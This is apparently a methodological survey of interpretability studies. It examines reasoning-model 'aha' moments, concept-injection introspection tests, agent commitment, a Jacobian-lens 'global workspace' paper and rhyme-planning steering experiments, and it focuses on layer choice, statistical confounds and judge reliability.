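In their main experiments, D'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with reinforcement learning and tested it on cryptic crossword clues, MATH-500 and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles to free a blocked car. They tested the model at 20 checkpoints and four temperatures. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics at ten checkpoints, for a total of 1,043,200 traces. Software searched each trace for cue words, and GPT-4o judged whether the traces with cue words contained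 a shift.

Shifts occurred in about 6.31% of all traces. For the 1.5B model, accuracy was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without one. The last column of the table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, estimated by a regression that compares traces of the same problem.

| Model and domain | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Same-problem difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
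| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% | −5.3 |

Events that met the full definition were rarer still, at 1.79% of samples, and even that is probably too high. An event with a gain must include at least one correct answer among at most eight shifted traces, so at least 12.5% of the flagged traces should be correct. In the paper's tables, the share never exceeds 8.2% and is often zero, so the software apparently did not enforce the third condition, the gain, in these analyses.

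Shifts, or visible changes of plan, are too rare to explain much of the 4-point improvement that the 1.5B model made during training. In mathematics, only 2.6% of the model's traces contained a shift, and 14.4% of those traces reached the right answer. Even if every one of those right answers was due to the shift, shifts added less than 0.4 points to the model's accuracy.

### Harder problems and earlier mistakes

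It is much less clear that shifts do harm. The gap between the pooled accuracies of 2.57% and 16.44% mostly reflects the mix of problems, because about 83% of the shifted traces come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solves. Even if shifts made no difference within any of the three domains, accuracy among shifted traces would be only about 5.2%.

Within mathematics, a model may change course more often on hard problems. The regression controls for this by comparing traces of the same problem, which makes the gap much smaller. For Qwen2.5-7B it falls from 38 points to 8, so most of the raw gap came from differences between problems. The remaining gaps in mathematics are statistically significant, but the crossword gap is not (p = 0.26). The sign of the raw crossword gap is also uncertain, because it is +10.5 points in one table and −6.2 in another, although both list 83,200 traces.

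The second attempts also point to question difficulty as a reason that traces with shifts are less accurate. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro prompted the models to reconsider and answer each question again. For Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0, first answers were 45 points less accurate when the trace contained a shift. Second answers to those questions were 41 points less accurate than second answers to the other questions, even though the questions were grouped by whether the first trace contained a shift.

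Even among traces of the same problem, those with a shift may be less accurate because the model changes course when a trace has already gone wrong. Suppose a model writes 100 traces for one problem and makes an early mistake in 40 of them. It reconsiders in 20 of those 40, and five recover. It carries on in the other 20, and none recovers. The remaining 60 traces have no mistake and no shift, and 54 of them end correctly. Accuracy is then 25% with a shift and 67.5% without one (54 of 80). This comparison makes shifts look very harmful, even though they raised the recovery rate after a mistake from zero to 25%.

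Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, with or without an inserted arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the word was a more sensitive sign of an error, but false alarms were also more common. It appeared in 73.7% of cases with an error, up from 47.1% before training, and in 25.4% of cases without one, up from 19.9%.

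To find out whether a shift helps, researchers would have to hold the trace fixed up to that point and compare continuations with and without the shift, much as Bogdan and colleagues did with sentences. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable inference and not a mechanism for self-correction, but they did not make this comparison, and their data can't distinguish the two. A model could change course because its reasoning is unstable and still benefit from the change.

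### GPT-4o as an event detector

The results also depend on whether GPT-4o can recognise a shift. In one check, D'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared its labels with those of six volunteers on 20 traces, and it agreed with the majority on 18. With so few traces, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The volunteers agreed less with one another, often differing about what counts as a change in thinking despite having the same instructions. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

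Another check used five versions of the judge's instructions. On MATH-500, these gave the same label in more than 98% of comparisons, mainly because shifts are rare. Even a judge that never reported a shift would usually agree with the others. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.66 and 0.77. All five versions required an explicit cue and a substantial revision, so the check tested only changes in the definition's wording.

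Kou and colleagues show that the choice of judge can change whether revisions appear to rise or fall. They had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. By the experts' labels, the estimated share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. On the same sentences, one language-model judge's labels gave a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, and another's gave a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%. The first judge's kappa with the experts was 0.64, but it greatly overcounted revisions in the earlier model. A judge can agree fairly well with people overall and still reverse a trend if its errors differ between the groups.

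D'Aliberti and Ribeiro report setting the thresholds on held-out data to match human labels as closely as possible, which limited their freedom to choose. They also searched the evaluation data for the settings most favourable to "aha" moments. This search strengthens their negative result, because even under the best settings the moments were rare and brought no reliable gain, though it would have been a problem if they had claimed to find such moments. They repeated the analysis with cue words alone and with the full definition, and neither showed a significant benefit.

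The researchers could also have defined other parts of the measurement differently. Their cue list includes "actually" and "instead" but excludes "but" and "maybe" on their own, both of which *SRPO* counts. The software labels a trace as unshifted if it contains no cue or if the judge is unsure. One version of the instructions to GPT-4o includes the line "Be conservative; these events are rare." This makes false alarms less likely, but it also biases the judge toward the expected result. To check the cue filter, the researchers had people read 100 responses without cue words, and the readers found no shifts. The filter therefore probably didn't miss many shifts in the 1.5B model's mathematics traces, but the check provides little evidence about other models.

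The prompt given to the tested models also matters. The crossword prompt includes an instruction to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" when a check fails, and a worked example in which a first attempt at "Shoe liner at home on fish" fails and a second gives INSOLE. One of the paper's examples of an "aha" moment in crosswords uses the same clue, and the model's second attempt repeats the prompt's solution almost word for word. The detector correctly found a cue and a change of plan, but the model had copied both from the prompt.

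### Telling a model to reconsider

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro also prompted the model to reconsider its answers. After it had answered, they queried it again with the same settings and added, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong.

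The paper's introduction links this gain to high entropy, but the figure covers all 320,000 mathematics traces. A separate analysis of 464,000 traces divides them by the average next-token entropy of the first response:

| First response | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 20% by entropy | 19.7% | 35.1% | 15.4 points |
| Other 80% | 35.9% | 41.8% | 5.8 points |

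Uncertain responses gained more from the second attempt, but they also had more errors to correct. When the researchers controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, entropy no longer predicted success on the second attempt (p = 0.15). But in a smaller experiment with three other prompts at the final checkpoint, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.2 to 2.5. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether entropy is a good guide to when a model should reconsider.

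The effect also varied between models, with accuracy rising by 6.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B but falling by 4.2 points for Llama 3.1-8B. All the prompts expressed doubt, and the study did not include a second pass with a neutral instruction such as "Continue". The gain could therefore come from the invitation to reconsider or from the extra computation.

### Small models and short answers

Most of these results come from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that wrote short answers. The mathematics prompt set a limit of 750 tokens, whereas R1-Zero learned to write thousands. A model that abandons its plan after 500 tokens has only 250 left to try another, so a useful change of plan could still end in a wrong answer.

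Models trained on reasoning traces also behave differently from these Qwen models. Kou and colleagues counted 3.25 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens in a 32B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. At that rate, a trace of 4,208 tokens, the average length in Thought Anchors, would contain about 14. A yes-or-no label for whether such a trace contains a cue is no longer informative, and it can't separate the uses of "wait" that mark a useful change of plan from those that don't.

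D'Aliberti and Ribeiro tested DeepSeek-R1 itself, along with GPT-4o, and found no consistent benefit from shifts. But R1 answered only 53% to 56% of the MATH-500 problems correctly in traces without a shift, while *DeepSeek-R1* reports an overall accuracy of 97.3%. The test conditions must have lowered R1's score, perhaps because of the token limit or strict answer matching. The judge also saw only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens, so it would have missed any later change of plan.

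The frequency of shifts in R1 is also uncertain. The paper's main text puts it between 0.00% and 0.25% of MATH-500 traces, depending on the temperature, but an appendix table gives 4.70% to 5.17%.

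## How do studies of model psychology choose the layer and moment of a mental event?

Some researchers identify "aha" moments from the text a model writes. Others look in the activations for mental events, such as a model noticing a foreign thought or an agent deciding what to do. They have to choose a layer as well as a moment, and they usually choose the layer by trying many and keeping the one that gives the best result.

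### Injecting a thought

In October 2025, Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice a change in their own activations. He calls the technique concept injection, and it is a form of steering:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record the residual stream at one layer just before it replies.
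2. Subtract the average for 100 other words, which leaves a vector for "bread".
3. Tell the model that a researcher will inject a "thought" into its network on half of the trials.
4. Add the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.
5. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

A reply counts as the event only if a second model, acting as judge, finds that it is coherent, claims to detect a thought, and names the right concept. A reply that mentions the word before claiming detection fails, because the model that wrote it could have read the word in its own output and inferred the rest.

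Lindsey injected concepts at layers from the beginning to the end of each network, at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 50 trials per combination. Claude Opus 4.1 did best about two-thirds of the way through, at strengths 2 and 4, where it succeeded on about 20% of trials. Injections in later layers sometimes made it mention the concept without recognising an injected thought. In other models the best layer was usually somewhere in the second half, though the peak was not always as sharp.

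The 20% comes from the best cell of a grid, so it probably overstates the true rate (the winner's curse). With 10 successes in 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. But the search can't have created the effect. Without an injection, the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in none of 100 trials, which puts their false-alarm rate below about 3%. Even at 3%, about two in a million sets of 50 trials would produce ten or more false alarms, and here the model also had to name the right word. Another version of the prompt, which invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, gave 18% in 50 trials. If Lindsey used the same layer and strength for it, this is a fresh measurement only slightly below the first.

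An injection might also just make a model say "yes" more often. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and found no increase in "yes" answers.

A different test of introspection worked best at a different layer. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident, but Opus 4.1 more often accepted it as its own if he had injected the word's vector earlier in the conversation. The effect was strongest slightly past the halfway point of the model's layers and absent at the two-thirds layer. Lindsey concludes that the two tasks rely on different mechanisms. A researcher who had fixed the two-thirds layer in advance would have reported a failure on the second task.

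Any computation that detects an injection has to come after it, so the best layer for an injection is not the layer where the model detects it.

### Replications on open models

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), with Lindsey as a co-author, tested injections across the layers of Gemma3-27B and chose layer 37 of 62 at strength 4, which gave the highest rate of detection with correct naming. The model detected about 39% of injections at that setting, with no false alarms, but only 10.8% at strength 2.

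They then looked for the layer that does the detecting by replacing the output of one feed-forward block at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the block in layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. It also had the largest effect when they injected at layer 29 instead of layer 37. The claim about layer 45 therefore doesn't depend on injecting at layer 37, which makes it a stronger claim about location than the peak of the sweep. But more than half of the detections remained without that block, so other components contribute too.

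Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran a larger replication with 821 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The table gives the highest and lowest rates across the layers they tried, averaged over strengths and excluding garbled or off-topic replies.

| Model | Claims detection | Also names the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% (layer 30) to 3.6% (layer 80) | 13.9% (layer 70) to 1.3% (layer 80) |
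| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% (layer 30) to 4.3% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) to 0.7% (layer 80) |

Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). The Llama rates are somewhat inflated, because Lederman and Mahowald dropped the strengths at which detection stayed below 25% even at the best layer. Qwen's peak of 53.9% at layer 30 is also uncertain, because it doesn't fit with another experiment in the paper, where Qwen's ordinary detection rates for layers 20 to 80 were 19.0% to 36.6%.

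In Qwen, the best layer depends on how a study defines noticing a thought. It is layer 30 if the model only has to claim that it detected a thought, and layer 70 if it must also name the concept, which is close to Lindsey's rule. Macar and colleagues used layer 75 for the same model. In Gemma, too, detection peaked in the middle layers, while the ability to name the concept grew towards the last layers.

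Lederman and Mahowald argue that detecting an injected concept and naming it are separate processes. A steered model tends to talk about the injected concept, so it can name the concept without insight into what was injected. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. When they stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected about as many injections but, at the later layers, mentioned the right concept much less often. The first token often showed whether the model would report an injection, while wrong guesses at the concept appeared after about 12 words and right ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

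### Models that say yes to everything

Smaller models failed the control that Claude passed. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B at eight layers and five injection strengths. At the best setting, the first layer at strength 5, the model seemed to detect injections with 97.3% accuracy (chance was 50%). But the injection raised the model's score for "yes" relative to "no" by about the same amount whether the question was about injections (3.19 points) or about facts such as breathing underwater (3.22 points). Across all 40 settings, the two increases were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.999). *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same for small open models, also across 40 settings, and notes that the problem may not arise in larger ones.

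Hahami and colleagues then replaced the yes-or-no question by injecting a vector into one of ten sentences and asking the model which one. The model was right up to 88% of the time when the injection was at layer 2, but did no better than chance beyond layer 8. They tried 77 settings with 500 predictions in each, but if the model had been guessing in all of them, its best score would have been only about 13%. So the small model is sensitive to injections in its first few layers, although its yes-or-no answers had shown only bias. It is less clear whether this counts as introspection, since unusual activations might just draw the model's attention to the altered sentence.

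The problem is subtler in larger models. Lederman and Mahowald found little bias when they asked simple factual questions. They then injected a thought into Qwen and asked it whether *another* model had received one. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" as often as it did about itself, although it had no evidence either way. They therefore concentrated on layers 20 to 35, where the two rates differed. This range excludes the layer where naming peaked. Even within it, at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen claimed to feel as if it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. At these layers, Qwen claimed to detect real injections more often than it made these false claims, so some of the effect remains.

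An earlier version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper took the gap between the two questions as evidence that the model has direct access to its own states. But the question about another model came in a much longer prompt. When they wrote equally long prompts about Qwen itself, detection in the early layers fell for those prompts too. A gap often remained with a shorter prompt about another model, but they say they are now less confident in the original interpretation. Designing a control also involves choices that can affect the result, and here prompt length accounted for much of it.

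The prompt can also determine whether there is any effect to locate. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) injected concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation, so the model wrote its reply without steering. According to Macar and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B detected 0.3% of these injections by default and 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection could work.

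### When an agent settles on a course

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for the point at which an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, has settled on an approach. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, where the agent searches for facts before answering. Each step consists of a thought, an action such as a search, and the result. At each step, they compared the ten runs' residual streams at the last token the model wrote, and they called high similarity "representational commitment". Because this measure compares runs, it can't show when a single run commits to an approach.

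Mehta and Datta tested whether similar activations partway through a task go with consistent behaviour over the whole task, which they measured by how much the runs varied in length. They scanned five steps and 11 layers, or 55 combinations, and focused on step 4 and layer 40, where more similar activations went with less variation in length (r = −0.35). This result survives a correction for all 55 tests, though they still label it exploratory. At step 4, the correlation was slightly stronger at layer 8 (−0.40), and layer 40 had the strongest correlation only among layers 32 to 80.

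Before the replications, they fixed the direction of the correlation they expected but left its location open.

| Model and task | Strongest step | Strongest layer | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, HotpotQA | 4 | 8 of 80 (40 in the later layers) | −0.40 (−0.35) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, HotpotQA | 4 | 64 of 80 | −0.65 |
| Phi-3-Medium, HotpotQA | 5 | 16 of 40 | −0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, StrategyQA | 3 | 56 to 72 of 80 | −0.83 |

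The correlation had the same sign every time, but where it was strongest varied with the model and the task. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, every layer from 8 to 80 gave a correlation stronger than −0.72, so no layer clearly stands out. The peak at step 4 in the first experiment is also less distinct than it looks. Because some runs finish early, only 65 questions had enough runs at step 5, compared with 94 at step 4, so part of the drop after step 4 could come from the change in questions.

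The correlation is harder to interpret. Runs that find the same documents will have similar activations and also behave similarly. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted consistency better than the activations did (r = −0.63), and after Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the activations added nothing significant. On HotpotQA, the correlation appeared only on the easy questions (−0.57, against −0.02 for the hard ones). Average similarity was 0.90 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, but the difference was not significant.

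Mehta and Datta also tried to cause commitment by adding an instruction at step 3 to commit to a strategy. Variation was 0.095 with the instruction, 28% lower than the 0.132 with neutral filler of the same length. Some of that difference arose because the filler made the agent more erratic. The ordinary agent's variation was 0.112, and the instruction's advantage over it was not significant after correction. Accuracy did not improve. They conclude that their measure detects stability, not correctness, and can't by itself show that an agent committed too soon.

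### Effort on hard problems and effort on the same problem

Measuring the length of a reasoning trace doesn't require choosing a layer, but researchers still choose which traces to compare, and that choice can reverse the result. Suppose ten people try an easy puzzle and ten try a hard one. On the easy puzzle, nine succeed in 30 seconds each and one gives up after 20. On the hard puzzle, one succeeds in 90 seconds and nine give up after 60. On each puzzle, success takes 50% longer than failure. Across both puzzles, however, the average success takes 36 seconds and the average failure 56, so failures appear to involve more effort.

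Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found this pattern in real data from people. The main task was H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles. Among attempts at the same puzzle, successful ones lasted about 27% longer. But people spent less time on the puzzles they solved more often. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so in the pooled data people spent about the same time on successes and failures.

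Reasoning models wrote longer traces on the puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. Judged by that comparison alone, models and people seem to distribute effort similarly, but they differed when they failed. The models' failed traces were about twice as long as their successful ones, while people who failed had often stopped early. This difference remained when Han-yu Wang compared attempts at the same puzzles. Some people who failed had worked hard too, with a median of 79 edits to the grid among the slowest quarter of failures, compared with 16 among the fastest.

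However, "the same puzzle" means something different for people and models. Many people attempted each puzzle, but the data contain only one attempt per model. The data therefore only allow comparisons between different models, and can't show that a given model writes more when it is about to fail. Showing that would require many samples from one model on one problem, which d'Aliberti and Ribeiro had in their study of "aha" moments.

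In a third task, a set of relational reasoning problems called Cortes, the direction of the result depended on the statistical model. When Han-yu Wang analysed the reasoning models alone, their successful traces were about 36% longer than their failed ones on the same problem. In a joint analysis with people, the same models' successful traces on the same 58 problems were about 39% shorter than their failed ones. The joint analysis uses one baseline per problem for both groups, and most of its data come from people. If models find a problem unusually hard and people don't, the baseline will be too low for the models, and their extra length can look like an effect of failing. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task, so neither figure is reliable. The result for intuitive reasoning is less vulnerable to the baseline problem, because the models' failed traces on that task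 were longer even when Han-yu Wang analysed the models separately.

### A workspace in the middle layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in 2026, makes a localisation claim about a whole band of layers. According to the paper, a model keeps a small set of representations that it can report and reason with, while most of its processing takes place outside them. The term "global workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that people become aware of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

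The researchers found these representations with the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the residual stream would change the final layer, both at the same token position and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. The reading for a residual stream vector h is then

softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. If J left h unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The Jacobian lens shows which words an activation tends to make the model say sooner or later. That helps to explain why Gu and colleagues found that its readings matched the next token only in the last layers.

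To decide which layers belong to the workspace, the researchers measured 25 evenly spaced layers, numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. Several statistics changed together at about layer 38, where the readings concentrated on a few words and the top word began to persist from one token to the next. At about layer 92 the lens switched to predicting the next token, so they placed the workspace between layers 38 and 92. Since the measured layers are about 4 points apart, the start could lie anywhere from 33 to 38, and the researchers acknowledge that skipping layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

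The paper also acknowledges a larger problem. These statistics all come from the lens, so layer 38 could be where the lens starts to work rather than where the workspace starts. To check, the researchers blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and tracked the activations without the lens. In the early layers, the activations shifted gradually as the blend changed. From about layer 38, they jumped to one country or the other. This is the best evidence for the boundary, because nothing in the method forced the jump to happen at the layer where the lens statistics had placed it. However, the test covers only country names.

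The evidence that models use these representations doesn't depend on an exact boundary. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Swaps like this worked on 70% of 50 prompts in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% in Haiku 4.5.

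The paper also repeats the injected-thought test, but in a form that tests whether the model can name the concept. The researchers started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model fill in the concept. They split each concept's vector into a workspace part, with only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. The workspace part produced correct reports almost as often as a pure lens direction did, and the remainder produced few. The researchers tried a range of strengths and chose the best one for each part, but that choice can't explain the difference, because the remainder did badly even at its own best strength.

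In another experiment, the researchers suppressed the workspace while asking models to describe their experience, and the models' language became more mechanical. Random changes of the same size had little effect. The researchers intervened only in layers 38 to 54 because intervening in later layers tended to make the replies incoherent. That is a sensible reason, but it means the outputs helped determine the choice of layers. In Haiku 4.5, the replies became incoherent before their tone changed.

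### What an outside reviewer accepted

Anthropic shared an advance draft of the paper with an outside interpretability researcher and asked for a public review. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results, which the reviewer had already suspected, and that the Jacobian lens reads it better than the logit lens does. The reviewer is more cautious about the lens as a practical tool, expecting it to suggest useful hypotheses but also to produce many false positives. The reviewer has no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace in the brain. The paper also makes finer claims about the workspace's properties, including its layers, and the reviewer isn't convinced of all of them.

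The reviewer and two colleagues also tried the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They found similar blocks of layers with less distinct edges, and the expected single workspace looked more like two or three overlapping bands. Swapping an intermediate concept changed the answers to factual questions, as in the paper, but swapping the answer always worked better. In Anthropic's models, the intermediate concept had its effect at earlier layers than the answer did, which is evidence that the model computes the concept before the answer. The reviewer suspects that the questions Qwen could handle were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that have closely related representations.

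The arithmetic result did not replicate on Qwen either. In the original, Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the lens showed 21 first, then 42 about eight points (only two measured layers) deeper, and 49 only in the final layers. The reviewer still found this result convincing in Anthropic's model, because an intervention with vectors computed without the lens gave the same layers. According to the review, the failure on Qwen could be due to a mistake in the replication or to a weaker model.

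## Do models plan a rhyme at the line break, as first reported?

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before it starts the line that the rhyme will end. They located this choice at the newline, the token that marks the line break. Several other teams have since looked for the same thing in open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Most of those models take the rhyme from the last word of the previous line, and only a few also rely on the newline.

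### The carrot and the rabbit

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, picking a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

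They then steered the model at one token at a time, suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting a feature for "green" found in another poem. The final word changed only when they steered at the newline. The "rabbit" features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme by promoting features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

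The sweep over positions used one poem. In a broader test, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases, presumably 35 of 50 lines, since 70% of 25 is not a whole number. It isn't entirely clear what counted as a success, because one line printed among the successes ends with "hare" after an injection of "rabbit".

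Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan. They call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample" and say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the cases as proof that a mechanism exists, which is weaker than claiming that Claude always plans its rhymes or that other models do.

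### What a transcoder does

The features come from a transcoder, a more interpretable substitute for a model's feed-forward blocks. Researchers train it to produce the same output as each block from the same input, but with many more units, called features. Training keeps most features at zero on any given input, so each feature, unlike most neurons, tends to represent a single thing, such as the word "rabbit".

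Given the block's input h, the transcoder's encoder computes how active each feature is, z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), and its decoder computes the output, W_dec z + b_dec. Each active feature adds its decoder direction to the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, in which one feature can write to several later layers.

To find features for a word, Lindsey and colleagues started from the word "rabbit" in the output and traced back which features had contributed to it. Another method, which takes less compute, is to search for features whose decoder direction raises the score of a chosen word. This finds features that make the model write the word, but it can miss features that represent a plan to write it later.

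### Seven combinations, one effective position

In September 2026, Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the claim on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using the cheaper method and publicly available transcoders. He divided the original result into three claims:

- **Position specificity.** Steering works at only one position.
- **Newline site.** That position is the newline before the line.
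- **Newline plan.** Features for the coming rhyme are active at the newline before the model writes the line.

The first claim alone is compatible with improvisation, because steering just before a word can push the model straight into writing it.

Jacopin's first prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme. In one, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth broke off at "And found a hidden passage". He suppressed features for words in "-out", injected a feature for "around", and measured the probability that the next word would be "around". He repeated this at every position and at eight strengths. The table gives the best result for each combination of model, transcoder and rhyme.

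| Model (transcoder features) | Rhyme suppressed | Best strength | Increase over baseline | Probability reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (426,000) | -out | 25 | 9,974,880 times | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (524,000) | -ee | 25 | 806,260 times | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (16,000 per layer) | -ation | 25 | 33,860 times | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (20,000 per layer) | -teen | 1 | 157 times | 0.0000045 |
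| Qwen3-1.7B (20,000 per layer) | -teen | 5 | 16.4 times | 0.0000018 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (20,000 per layer) | -ation | 10 | 5.4 times | 0.0000015 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (20,000 per layer) | -ation | 2.5 | 3.8 times | 0.0000008 |

In all seven combinations, steering worked at only one position, which was the last token of the prompt in six cases and the token before it in the seventh. Steering at the newlines had no effect at any strength. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 earlier sweeps with other poems and rhymes. All 247 with a detectable effect peaked at the last token.

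The results confirmed position specificity, but the effective position was next to the word the model was about to write. Jacopin's earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), had described results from two of these models as "consistent with" those from Claude. The peak was at the last token there too, so those results supported only the first of the three claims. That paper's code had also shown rhyme features active at the last token, but it mistakenly read the model's state after the feed-forward block instead of before it. With the error corrected, the features' activity was exactly zero.

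### Strength, feature and scale of measurement

The results in the table depend on choices that the original paper does not specify. According to Jacopin, the paper gives no steering strength, and the best strength in his tests ranged from 1 to 25. For Qwen3-0.6B on the "-teen" poem, the effect fell steadily as the strength rose, so a researcher who tried only strong steering would have seen little of it.

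The choice of injected feature made an even larger difference. In the third row of the table, Jacopin multiplied the probability of the target word, "myself", by 3.5 when he injected the top feature for the whole rhyme group, and by 33,860 when he injected the feature closest to "myself". On the "-teen" poems, the rhyme-group feature worked about three times better than the specific one, so neither rule for choosing a feature is always best.

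An increase of 33,860 times also sounds more impressive than it is, because the probability only reached 0.009. Only the first two combinations raised the probability enough to change the text in a noticeable share of samples. In the last one, the probability nearly quadrupled, but the model would still write the injected word only about once in 1.2 million attempts. Jacopin recommends reporting the ratio and the probability together, which avoids this problem.

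### Random features peak in the same place

A reviewer of an earlier version of the paper objected that the peak in the position sweep might show where steering is most powerful rather than where the model settles on a rhyme. Steering at the last token acts directly on the next word, while steering at an earlier token can affect that word only through attention.

To test this, Jacopin took the three combinations with the largest effects and replaced the injected feature with ten random features from the same layer, and then with ten random directions of the same length. For each random feature, he tracked the word it most promotes.

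| Model | Random features that peaked at the last token | Highest probability from a random feature | Probability from the chosen feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 0.0000036 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 of 10 | 0.0029 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6 of 10 | 0.0023 | 0.009 |

The random features usually reproduced the location of the peak but not its size. In Gemma the chosen feature was over 100,000 times as effective as the best random one, and in Llama about 300 times, so these effects are specific to the features. In Qwen it was only four times as effective, which is weak evidence. The location of the peak, however, tells us nothing about rhyme. (In a Gemma model with random weights, the same procedure produced no comparable peak.)

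This objection applies less to the original newline result. The newline comes several words before the rhyme, and in Claude, steering at positions closer to the rhyme had no effect. If late positions had a general advantage, steering there would have worked better than steering at the newline.

Jacopin had registered a prediction that no random feature or direction would raise the target word's probability more than tenfold. The prediction held for Gemma but failed for Llama and Qwen. The targets for those two models were the common words "that" and "myself", and many random draws multiplied their tiny baseline probabilities by 10 to 200. He then switched to a limit on the probability itself, which stayed below 0.00007 in all 60 draws. The new measure is better, and he discloses the change, but he chose it after seeing the results.

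### Steering while the model writes the whole line

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also ended the prompts at the newline after the third line, steered the models there, and let them write the fourth line. He sampled 8,640 lines from three models, one of them with two transcoders.

Steering at the newline set the first word of the next line. With the smaller Gemma transcoder, 703 of 720 steered lines began with "around", and none of the unsteered lines did. In Llama, 470 of 540 steered lines began with the injected word, compared with 1 of 540 unsteered lines. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word but still ends with the poem's own rhyme.

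Whether steering also changed the rhyme depends on how we count. The table shows four of the six counts that Jacopin reports for Gemma, with p-values from a standard test for comparing two proportions.

| What counts as a changed rhyme | Unsteered | Steered | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last word rhymes with "around" (the registered count) | 21 | 38 | 0.03 |
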